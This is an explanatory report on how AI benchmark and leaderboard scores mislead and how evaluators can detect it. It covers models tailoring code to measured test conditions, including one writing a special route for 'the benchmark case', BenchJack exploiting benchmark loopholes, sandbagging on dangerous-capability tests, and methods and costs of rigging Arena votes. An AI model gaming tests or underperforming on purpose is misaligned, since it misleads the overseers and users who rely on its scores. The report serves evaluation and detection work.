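An evaluator can keep some test conditions secret until the work is finished. Gallego (2026) did this in *Gaming Without an Attacker* with 22 tasks of speeding up programs for graphics chips. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 proposed one new version per round, and the software kept it only if it was faster under the measured conditions. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once under a condition not used in the selection, such as a different problem size.

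In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original under the measured conditions. In 16 of these (30%), the gain didn't carry over. Gallego examined each one.

| Why the gain didn't carry over | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program favoured the measured conditions and was slow elsewhere | 9 |
| The program gave wrong results under other conditions | 2 |
| The general approach suited only the measured data | 3 |
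| The chip was already near its limit, so no gain was possible | 2 |

In one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast route for the value 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The program ran eight times as fast as the original in the measured setting, but 10% slower when the value was 3. Another program ran twice as fast in the measured setting but three times slower in the other. It had no special route, so reading the code would not have revealed the problem.

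The two cases in the last row are false alarms. The test also missed four programs, which passed because three task descriptions accidentally named the secret condition and the programs contained a special route for it. Counting those four and leaving out the two false alarms gives 18 of 53, or 34%. The true rate could be quite different, since Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task only once.

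Nobody should be able to guess the secret condition. Models can predict sizes such as 256 and 1,024, so Gallego's grids of 192 and 1,536 caught programs that would have passed at more conventional sizes. The evaluator also has to measure both speed and correctness. All nine programs in the first row gave correct results under the secret condition, but eight ran slower than the original.

Gallego also gives a mathematical limit on how far scores can mislead after repeated testing. Suppose the evaluator tells a provider k times whether its latest version beat the previous best. With N randomly chosen test items and scores between 0 and 1, the true score is, with probability 1 − β, no more than r below the measured one:

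$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For 500 items and 95% confidence, r is 6 percentage points with no feedback and 15 points after 27 comparisons. These are worst cases, and a real provider would usually gain much less. But they hold whatever the provider does or intends, so an evaluator can use them to decide how many submissions to allow before replacing the questions.

### What this means for proving intent

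In Gallego's experiment, the software kept whichever programs scored best. These were often tailored to the measured conditions, even though nobody had told the models to game the test.

A failed transfer therefore shows that a score is misleading but gives little evidence about intent. The remark about "the benchmark case" doesn't establish intent either, because an AI model wrote it and the engineers running the process might never have read it. To prove intent, an investigator would need evidence about people's decisions, such as an order for practice questions copied from the test, or messages showing that managers knew about the problem and published the score anyway.

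Anti-doping rules avoid this problem by holding athletes responsible for a banned substance in their bodies whether or not they meant to take it. Evaluators could similarly correct or withdraw a score that fails on held-back conditions without accusing anyone, and reserve penalties for cases with evidence of intent. Simply forbidding tailoring is unlikely to work. One of Gallego's tasks banned programs with the measured value built in, so the winning program read the value while running and then selected its special route.

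### Flaws in the tests themselves

A high score may also come from a loophole in the benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an AI system that searches agent benchmarks for ways to score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

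Most of the cheating exploited a few basic design mistakes, such as letting the agent work in the same environment as the software that grades it. A coding agent then repaired the flaws, and BenchJack attacked again. On four better-designed benchmarks, the share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly all to under 10% within three rounds, and to zero on two of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after one round of repairs, and Wang and colleagues think benchmarks like these need a redesign.

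The audit shows what a model could do, but it doesn't measure how many published scores came from loopholes. Wang and colleagues do cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the project's history. Anyone who had read the records of its runs could have seen the copying, but someone who saw only the score would have taken it for the work of a very good programmer.

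An evaluator should try to exploit flaws in its own benchmark before publishing it, and read a sample of the successful runs afterwards. Otherwise it may accuse a provider of tailoring a model to the benchmark when the model only exploited a flaw in the test.

### Deliberately low scores

On tests for dangerous abilities, a score is suspicious when it is too low. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A provider could sandbag by submitting a weakened model or giving the model poor tools and too few attempts. A model might also sandbag on its own if its training rewarded it for appearing harmless.

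Evaluators could predict a model's score from its results on other tests and check whether the actual score is much lower. A model that does very well in general biology and chemistry should not do very badly on a closely related test. Evaluators could make the prediction with the formula of Ho and colleagues, who didn't use it for this purpose. Its typical error is about 10 percentage points, so a score would have to fall about 20 points below the prediction to stand out. Predictions are also less accurate for benchmarks with few published scores, which probably include many tests of dangerous abilities.

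Clumsy sandbagging can show up in a model's answers. On 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, guessing gives about 50 correct answers. Guessing would give 35 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a model that scores 35 probably knows some of the answers and is avoiding them. A more careful sandbagger would aim for a believable score. Evaluators can make this harder by testing the same skill in several forms, including some that don't look like a safety test, and checking whether the results agree.

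Evaluators can also compare the tested model with the public one, using the methods for catching a swapped leaderboard entry. If a provider weakened the model only for the test, the two models' answers to ordinary prompts may differ as well.

A low score can also have an innocent explanation. Many models refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have answered correctly, so evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse. A provider may also have removed dangerous material from the training data. The model would then score well on general biology and poorly on the dangerous part, which is the pattern that looks suspicious. Brief extra training on similar but harmless questions can help distinguish a hidden ability from missing knowledge. A model with a hidden ability may recover it after a few examples, while one that never learned the material should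 improve slowly. Neither outcome is certain, and evaluators can try this only if the provider lets them retrain the model.

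## How could a leaderboard detect rigged votes and entries?

Best-of-N selection and shaping work even when every vote is honest. Someone can also manipulate a public leaderboard by casting dishonest votes, or by entering extra models so that honest votes produce a different ranking. Neither method has to involve the model that benefits.

### Why votes on other models count

Suppose three models have met in pairs, 100 times each, with no ties.

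| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 48, B wins 52 |
| A against C | A wins 60, C wins 40 |
| B against C | B wins 57, C wins 43 |

When every pair has met equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks competitors by their total wins. B has 109, A has 108 and C has 83, so B is first. Now someone adds two votes for C over B. B looks slightly weaker and C slightly stronger, so A's 60 wins over C count for more. A now ranks just ahead of B, although A took part in neither of the added battles.

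Alternatively, someone enters an exact copy of C that gets the same results as C against A and B. A now has 168 wins and B has 166, so A ranks first even though every vote was honest and B still beats A head to head.

The copy matters because these results don't fit the formula, which gives each model a single strength. B beats A, so B should also do better than A against C, but it does worse. Chance could explain that here, but differences in taste and subject can produce the same pattern however many votes there are. If preferences followed the formula exactly and there were enough votes, a copy of C would change nothing.

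Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace both weaknesses to the Borda count, a voting system that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Bradley-Terry rankings implicitly work in much the same way. Tactical voting and adding extra candidates have both worked in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

### How far a model can rise

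Fleisig and colleagues simulated several manipulation strategies on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. The manipulator could add up to 10,000 votes, or ten copies of a model.

| Strategy | What the manipulator does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated voting | Works out which vote helps the target most in each battle | 20 places |
| Simple voting | Votes for the target if it appears, otherwise for the worse answer | 15 places |
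| Prompting | Votes honestly, but only in a language that suits the target | 15 places |
| Extra entries | Adds ten copies of the most helpful model | 15 places |
| Extra entries and prompting | Combines the two | 45 places |

These are the most extreme cases. Extra entries usually raised a model by one to seven places, and only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined strategy. Smaller rises take fewer votes, and many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000.

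The prompting figures are probably too high. The researchers copied existing battles in the target's best language, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. A model that did well in 20 Hungarian conversations may have been lucky, and the simulation then copies those results thousands of times. This is the winner's curse again, because the best language is picked from about 40. In the researchers' regression, models with fewer battles in their best language tended to rise further, which fits this suspicion. However, models also rose by up to 14 places when the researchers instead grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics, which presumably cover many more battles.

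In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks using a much larger set of 1.7 million votes on 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, about 1% of the total, they raised their targets by roughly ten places, compared with four when they rigged only the target's own battles. Even if the target never appeared, it rose five or six places. In these simulations, the attacker knew which models were answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to identify the models with a classifier, and two versions of the method raised targets by an average of five and three places.

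Neither team tried to move the live rankings. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to move rankings grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Adding 10% to the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would take about 920,000 votes. Arena's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the simulated one.

A leaderboard's size gives much less protection to a new model's score. If a new model has won half of its 3,000 votes, adding 100 rigged wins would raise its win rate to 51.6% and its score by about 11 points, enough to change the order at the top. Arena also shows new models more often, so an attacker would encounter the target model sooner.

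### Making an attack expensive

To vote for a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified most models with more than 95% accuracy just by counting the words in answers to well-chosen prompts. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) traced about 87% of images to the right model out of 19.

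If anonymity is this weak, an evaluator has to make the voting itself expensive. Huang and colleagues, who worked with Arena's developers, calculate the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

N is the number of battles the attacker starts, m is the number allowed per account, and the three c's are the costs of an account, a battle and a program that recognises the target. In one simulation, 696 votes moved a Google model from second place to first, but the attacker had to start 45,000 battles to cast them because the target rarely appeared.

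Without defences, the attacker's only real cost is about $440 for the recognition program. If Arena allowed 50 battles per account and a fake account cost $1, the attacker would need 900 accounts, adding only $900. Counting each prompt only once would be far more effective, because the attacker would need a new prompt and a new recognition program for every battle. That would cost about $2.20 per battle, or $99,000 in total.

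A provider promoting its own model could avoid most of that expense by logging every answer the model gives and checking whether either answer on the screen is in the log.

In January 2025, Arena had bot protection, rate limits and a test for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. It said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, but a careful attempt might have gone unnoticed. Arena doesn't mention checks for rigged votes in its April 2026 policy, and in its FAQ it invites visitors to vote as often as they like.

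TTS Arena, a leaderboard for synthetic speech, publishes stricter rules. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old and can't skip a battle. A vote affects the public ratings only if the voter used an unchanged sentence from the site's pool. This stops voters from using tailored prompts, but providers could train on a fixed pool. It also doesn't guarantee that models stay anonymous, since Naseh and colleagues identified which models made the images without choosing the prompts.

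### Finding unusual voters

Arena's published test compares each voter with earlier ones. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a leaderboard for answers to scientific questions, applies the same test to each internet address. For every vote, the evaluator calculates p, the share of earlier votes on the same pair with a rating at least as high as the new one. A vote for a model that usually loses to that opponent can therefore have a low p. After j votes, the evaluator combines them:

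$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

It calculates M at five random points in the voter's record and flags the voter if M is above the threshold at any of them. Suppose someone votes 20 times for models that win only a fifth of such battles. Each p is about 0.2, so M is about 64, just above the threshold of 60 at the 10% significance level.

The only public measurement of how well this test works on Arena appears to be a small one by Chiang and colleagues. They compared 25 abnormal users, who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish, with 25 normal users. At the 10% significance level, the test flagged 13 of the abnormal users (52%) and one of the normal users (4%). At those rates, if one voter in 100 were abnormal, only about 12% of flags would be correct. The abnormal users were also careless or bored, so they should be easier to catch than someone trying to evade the test.

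In simulations by Huang and colleagues, an attacker who voted at random whenever the target model was absent could be detected, but one who followed the public ranking in those battles did not stand out. To catch the second kind of attacker, the researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores, because the attacker would then copy the errors. But adding more noise makes the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

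Min and colleagues got similar results. Suspending voters who made the same choice 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. A more advanced attacker who cast about 20% of their votes normally reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The researchers also tried discarding every vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on the scores. The best rigging strategies still gained six or seven places, and a filter like this would also discard honest votes for unlikely winners, making the favourites look stronger than they are.

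A filter for suspicious votes could wrongly penalize a strong model. On 23 July 2026, a model called Audar-TTS-V1-Pro won 91 of 92 battles on a leaderboard for Arabic speech. A proposed filter would have dropped it from second place to fifteenth. Rashad reports in *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* that reviewers judged the votes legitimate because the model was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic. The platform kept all 6,622 of its votes and added separate rankings by dialect.

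That explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since there was little data from other days on the model's Gulf Arabic. The surge also looks the same as one caused by a prompting strategy, in which people vote honestly but skew the choice of prompts. Separate rankings were a sensible response because they make the skew visible whether or not anyone intended it.

Outsiders usually can't run these checks. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Arena data doesn't identify the voters, so one person could have cast many of the votes.

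### Changing how votes count

An evaluator can also make small shifts matter less by reporting close models as tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three votes out of 57,477, or adding nine, changed the top model on an Arena dataset. Swapping two models so that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. An attacker would therefore have to change or add more votes to break a tie, but reporting ties wouldn't help if journalists ignored them and reported only which model is first.

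Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering prompting strategies by grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally. This would stop thousands of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking. But it would also give a small language as much influence as English, so a few hundred rigged votes in that language could affect the ranking more than they do now.

To counter extra entries, they propose counting wins by strong models more heavily than wins by weak ones. At their preferred setting, this cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased from 2.74 to 2.81. The defence therefore limits the extreme cases, but adding entries can still improve a model's ranking.

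*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which a provider publicly enters several copies of its own model to get more chances at a lucky score. The paper proposes making each provider rank its own entries in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the entries involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a provider ranks copy X above copy Y, but X scores 1,410 and Y scores 1,425. Both then get 1,410. If X gets the lucky 1,425 instead, it keeps that score, but it could have had the same luck without Y, so entering the second copy gains the provider almost nothing.

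This solution doesn't cover variants that a provider tests privately and withdraws. The proof also assumes that voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but real preferences depart from it, which is why copies of other models can shift a ranking. Evaluators would also need to look for duplicates, for example by comparing entries' answers to the same prompts, as auditors do to catch a swapped model. Arena's newer rule that models must come from their original developers should at least stop people from entering copies of someone else's model.

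A similarity alert would still need review, because labs have good reasons to release related models. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding an existing model family could move other models by one to four places, though random variation explained part of the movement. A rival's rank can therefore fall after an ordinary launch.

### Accounts with nothing at stake

Bookmakers and leaderboard operators can both look for groups of accounts that make the same unusual choice within minutes of each other. Leaderboard operators can also read the prompts, which may show that many accounts used the same script. But a regulated bookmaker knows who its customers are, how much they bet and where their winnings go, whereas a leaderboard's voters may be anonymous, risk no money and receive nothing from the leaderboard. Votes are also all the same size, so an operator can't look for unusually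 large ones, as a bookmaker can with bets.

When an alert is weaker, evaluators could leave the suspicious votes out of a provisional score while they investigate, much as a bookmaker can hold back a payout. They should publish the score with and without those votes, since the Arabic case shows how much an exclusion can change the result.

Proof that someone rigged the votes doesn't show that the provider ordered it. The culprit might be a fan, an employee acting alone, someone who had bet on the ranking, or a rival trying to get the provider into trouble. Payments from the provider to the voters, or voting accounts that it controlled, would be much stronger evidence of its involvement. So would votes that reliably picked out a new model in its first hours on the site, before outsiders could have learned to recognise its answers.

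## How could evaluators detect strategic timing, and would betting markets help?

A provider can end a test when the score looks good, publish a score before the public can use the model, or time a launch to answer a rival. Ending a test this way makes the score too high, while the other two tactics affect only who hears about the score and when. Statistical methods can therefore help a lot with early stopping but help less with launch dates, where the dispute is mostly about the provider's motive.

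### Looking too often

Medical researchers faced optional stopping long before AI labs did, because doctors want to end a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how the overall risk of a false alarm changes when researchers test the growing data several times and accept a 5% risk each time. The table assumes the two treatments are equally good.

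| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five separate experiments would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Five looks at one experiment do so less often because each look reuses the earlier data. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. Pocock's remedy, in the last column, is to require stronger evidence at every look, but researchers must decide beforehand how many looks to take.

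This can happen without bad faith. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 had already analysed interim results, and most had no rule for when to stop. In one lymphoma trial, the difference at the fifth analysis would have been significant in a single test but missed the stricter 1.58% threshold for repeated testing.

Leaderboards make the problem worse because they compare many models at once. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times. Standard methods for calculating a model's possible ranks, set to a 5% error rate, produced at least one false result in 30% to 51% of runs.

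### What a good moment is worth

Suppose a provider could watch its Arena score from vote number a to vote number b and publish it at its highest point. If each vote adds independent noise, the score moves like a random walk that gradually settles down, and the average gain is about

$$347\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}}$$

This comes to about 7 points between 1,000 and 3,000 votes, and under 4 points between 2,000 and 3,000 votes. A real provider would gain less, since it can't know in advance which peak will be the highest. Picking the best of 27 identical copies gives a larger gain, about 13 points at 3,000 votes.

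Even if nobody can stop the test, a provider can choose when to take a screenshot. Imagine a newcomer exactly as good as the leader, whose own score has already settled. The chance that the newcomer is ahead at some point between its 1,000th and 10,000th votes is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\frac{1000}{10000}} \approx 90\%$$

So "our model reached first place" is a very weak claim unless the provider also says how long it stayed there.

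Optional stopping, where a provider ends a test at a high point, should leave a trace in the order of the votes, because the luck is concentrated near the end. If the provider instead picks the luckiest of several variants after 3,000 votes each, the winner's luck is spread evenly over its votes, on average. An evaluator could compare the win rate in the last 300 votes with the rate in the first 2,700. A rise from 50% to 55% gives a z-score of 1.64, at the usual 5% threshold. That is weak evidence from a single test, but the evaluator could pool dozens of tests. Withdrawn variants should show a bad run just before the provider gave up. Changes in opponents or voters can also produce such runs, so the evaluator would have to adjust for those first.

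### Evidence that stays valid at any moment

It would be better to make peeking harmless. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods whose guarantees hold however often people check the results and whenever they stop. These methods treat evidence as a gambler's winnings.

Say the gambler starts with $1 and, before each decisive vote between A and B, stakes a fixed share λ of the money on A at even odds. After w wins and l losses, the gambler has

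$$(1+\lambda)^w\,(1-\lambda)^l$$

If A is no better than B, these bets are fair at best, and a theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 implies that the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator can therefore check the gambler's money after every vote and declare A better once it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of error over the whole test.

If the gambler stakes 10% of their money on each vote, 550 wins and 450 losses turn $1 into about $150, well above the $20 needed, but 510 wins and 490 losses leave only about 5 cents. A 2% stake suits such a small advantage better, but the gambler would still need about 15,000 direct votes on average to reach $20 if A truly wins 51% of the time. A conventional test that checks the results only once needs about as many votes for an 80% chance of detecting the same advantage, so being able to check repeatedly requires surprisingly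 few extra votes here.

Nobody knows the right stake in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average the winnings of five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. To turn pairwise comparisons into ranks, they start with every possible ordering of the models and remove an ordering once the gamblers betting against it have won enough on average. They report only what holds in every remaining ordering.

Their method requires all models to answer the same questions in random order, which suits static benchmarks but not Arena. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces SERPANT, a similar method for pairwise votes. SERPANT also uses earlier results to choose which models to compare next, so that fewer votes go to matchups whose outcome is already clear.

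Static benchmarks allow another kind of peeking, because many models answer slightly differently each time and a provider can rerun the test. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models through GSM8K's mathematics problems 20 times. In nine of the runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, always because of three closely matched models. Their anytime-valid method confirmed which model was better in 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs.

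These guarantees account for when a test stops but not for how many tests were run. If a provider privately tests 27 variants, each has a chance to reach $20 by luck. A simple correction would raise the threshold to 27 × $20, or $540, but the evaluator has to know about all 27. The guarantee also applies only to the claim that A is better. The measured lead will still tend to be too large if someone stops the test at a high point.

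### What Arena's rules leave open

For public models, Arena prevents most of this by continuing the test and publishing the score whatever it is. It lists a model when the rating "stabilizes", after at least 1,000 votes, but its policy doesn't define "stabilizes". This stopping rule also depends on the data. It should be harmless if Arena judges stability by the width of the confidence interval, which shrinks at about the same pace for lucky and unlucky models. Arena could remove the doubt by fixing the number of votes in advance.

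A provider may withdraw an unreleased model at any time, but Arena says it shares the results once enough votes have come in. If providers can't see a running score, they have little basis for deciding when to withdraw. But the policy doesn't forbid testing the same model again under a new label, and a provider that does this until it gets a good score is effectively using best-of-N selection.

Early publication is much easier to police, because anyone can check whether a provider kept its public promise to make the model generally available within two weeks of the score. The provider still gets up to two weeks of publicity for a model that most customers can't build on yet. Static benchmarks generally have no such deadline, so a lab can announce a score long before outsiders can test the model.

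### Launches that come in clusters

Singh and colleagues cite rapid changes in first place as a sign that big labs had several models ready. In November 2024 the lead went from Google to OpenAI and back to Google, and on 4 March 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place. They write that their simulations show how testing many variants could produce such rapid turnover, but the simulations cover only scores and not launch dates.

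Google's two models from November 2024 were called Exp 1114 and Exp 1121, apparently after their dates, both Thursdays. A weekly release schedule would produce the same sequence even if Google had ignored OpenAI, though it would still fit the suspicion that Google was preparing more than one version. The coincidence in March is weaker evidence about launches, because the day a model reaches first place also depends on when Arena has enough votes.

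It is easy to look back and find weeks when rivals launched close together, so a fair test needs a rule chosen before anyone examines the dates. An analyst could count how often two rivals launch within three days of each other, then repeat the count thousands of times, keeping one company's dates and moving the other's to random days. If only 2% of the shuffled calendars contain at least as many close pairs as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real timing.

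Arena's changelog allows a rough version. Between 1 May and 26 October 2026, a period of 179 days, the text leaderboard gained new OpenAI models on four dates (counting a repeated entry once) and new Anthropic models on eight. Each OpenAI date has a seven-day window around it, so random dates would produce about

$$\frac{4 \times 8 \times 7}{179} \approx 1.25$$

close pairs. There was one, on 25 September. That is no sign of clustering, but the test is feeble. With so few dates, it would take about four close pairs to be significant.

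Even the one pair is misleading, because Arena added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to the text leaderboard in a single batch that day. DeepSeek's model had already been on the coding leaderboard since 10 September. A test based on listing dates would partly reflect when Arena updates its leaderboards, so an analyst should use the companies' announcement dates.

Real clusters also have ordinary causes. Labs plan around the same conferences and holidays, and may get access to new chips at about the same time. Moving each launch only within its own month or quarter would account for some of this. A company may also release a finished model because a rival has just launched and customers are comparing products, which is normal competition.

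The order in which labs launch could be more informative. A lab that habitually responds to a rival's launches should launch just after the rival more often than just before. Launching just before would suggest that the lab had heard about the rival's plans, or had only read public rumours. Arena could also compare launch dates with its private-testing records. If a lab usually launches two weeks after its last private test but once waits two months, until the day after a rival's announcement, it was probably holding the model back, though it might have been fixing a safety problem. Neither would break Arena's rules or make the lab's score less accurate.

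### Contracts on first place

People can bet on these rankings at Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets. A contract there pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance.

Kalshi and Polymarket both run monthly contracts on first place in Arena's text ranking, as DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) explains. Each Kalshi contract names a model, while each Polymarket contract names a company. For the December 2026 contracts, Kalshi will check the ranking on the 31st at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. Both use the version without "style control", Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Polymarket also ignores models that have only an automatic AutoEval rating.

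A bet on a company can win when bets on individual models lose. In October 2026, Polymarket's market on companies paid out on Google, but all three models listed in Kalshi's market lost. A falling price for one Gemini model on Kalshi may just mean that traders expect another Gemini model to overtake it.

| Month | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume | Winning company on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
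| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $471,000 | Google |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.2 million | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $56,000 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | $4.2 million | $254,000 | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $97,000 | Google |

According to the exchanges' own data feeds, Polymarket's volume fell by almost 90% between December 2025 and October 2026, and the two exchanges' November contracts had together drawn about $1.95 million by 24 November. Volume counts every trade, including repeat trades of the same contract, so the money at risk at any moment is smaller.

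After the hectic weeks of 2024, the monthly results were more stable, and the company in first place at the end of the month changed only twice in 15 months. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, and Anthropic won every month from February to September 2026.

Some contracts can pay out on a model's rank or score at a single moment. A Kalshi contract, reproduced in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, pays if a company has the top model before 1 January 2027, so a brief lead may be enough. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows a similar contract on the highest score, with only 378 traders and $89,000 in volume. Another, in Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model*, depends on the model's Arena score the day after its release. Anyone who had seen private test results would have a good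 idea of that score before other traders.

### Trading on inside knowledge

In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported. The timing is suspicious but proves little by itself, because rumours often precede a launch and people notice the accounts that guessed right rather than those that wrongly bet on the week before.

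Documented insider trading tends to involve deadline contracts like this one. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved a question of the form "Will X happen by date Y?". It also describes a search by Gómez-Cram and colleagues through the full trading history of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which flagged 1,950 for possible trading on non-public information. These accounts are only leads. A screen that wrongly flagged one honest account in 1,000 would produce about 1,700 names even if nobody had cheated.

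The biggest case involving an AI company concerns bets on popular searches, not model rankings. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that he is accused of looking up confidential data on the year's most popular searches and betting about $2.75 million on 25 outcomes, for a profit of more than $1.2 million. He entered no plea at his first court appearance, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

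An outside engineer noticed the trades first. Polymarket's international exchange doesn't require traders to identify themselves, but it records every trade publicly, so anyone can study an account's history. Kalshi knows its customers' names and compares them with employment records and social media. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026.

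Companies have begun to treat such bets like insider trading in shares. The Information found that more companies were making sure their trading bans covered prediction markets. OpenAI reportedly fired an employee in 2026 for using confidential information on these sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026). A Kalshi representative in the article called corporate insider trading "exceedingly rare if it happens at all". Prosecutors charged the Google engineer nine days later, though over bets on a rival exchange.

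Kalshi's rules for the yearly contract bar employees of the leaderboard and anyone with material non-public information from trading. As written, the rules cover a lab employee who has seen a private score, but they are hard to enforce because the employee can pass the information to a friend, and few people outside Arena and the lab know who has seen which result.

### What a price alarm could show

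An evaluator could copy bookmakers by raising an alert when the market price departs from a forecast. The forecast would be fairly simple, since the current scores and their intervals are public and the main uncertainty is whether a rival will launch something better before the deadline. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 97% chance that Google would win the month. If it had dropped to 60% within an hour without any news, the most likely explanation would have been that somebody knew, or thought they knew, that a rival would release a strong model that week.

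That model's score could be perfectly honest. In football, advance knowledge of a result is itself suspicious, because normally nobody has it. At an AI lab, dozens of people may know a launch date or a private score simply because they work on the model. Suppose 20% of launches have inflated scores and insiders trade ahead of 30% of all launches, honest or not. Among the launches that set off an alarm, the share with inflated scores is

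$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.30} = 20\%$$

which is no higher than before. The alarm has found a leak and says nothing about the score. Silence would say little either, because a lab that inflates a score to win customers or investors has no need to bet on it.

Price data would be more useful against people who rig votes to win bets. Heavy betting on a long-shot model, followed by a burst of votes for it shortly before the market settles, would be hard to explain innocently. But evaluators would have to look for this pattern quickly, and *ForesightFlow* (2026) stresses that informed trading is much harder to detect as it happens than afterwards.

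The contracts also create a new reason to rig votes. If the second-placed model trades at 30 cents, a gambler who buys 25,000 contracts for $7,500 makes a $17,500 profit if that model finishes first. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, moving a model from second place to first cost about $1,340 with a limit of 50 battles per account, and $99,000 if each prompt counted only once. The profit would cover the attack in the first case but not in the second. Arena has grown since then, so the cheaper attack would probably cost more today.

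Thin trading offers some protection. An order for 25,000 contracts would equal about a quarter of Kalshi's October volume in this market, so it would push up the price and attract attention. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the contract's official terms, also sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per model and member. Exchanges typically question traders whose positions exceed such levels. But a group of friends could split a bet to stay below the level, much as match-fixers spread their bets over many accounts.

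A more serious weakness is that, under its terms, Kalshi ignores any revision to the leaderboard after the contract expires. A vote-rigger therefore needs the false ranking to last only until 10 a.m. on a known date. If Arena removes the rigged votes that afternoon, the payout still stands unless Kalshi opened a review before settling the contract. The exchanges could make this much harder by paying out on a model's average rank over a week, or by waiting until Arena has checked the last few days' votes.

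## What have benchmark operators done when they caught manipulation?

The organisers of an image-recognition contest caught a company submitting about 200 sets of results despite a limit of two a week, ten years before researchers counted Meta's private variants on Arena. Operators of processor benchmarks, phone benchmarks and data-science contests have also caught manipulation. The operators usually had stronger evidence than a suspicious score. For example, some had a server log or the cheat's own code.

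### Two hundred submissions to ImageNet

In the ImageNet challenge, programs named the objects in photographs. The organisers kept the labels of 100,000 test photographs secret, so teams had to upload their answers to a server to get a score. A program made five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In its first notice about the case, ImageNet (2015) quoted the limit on submissions from its server page: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

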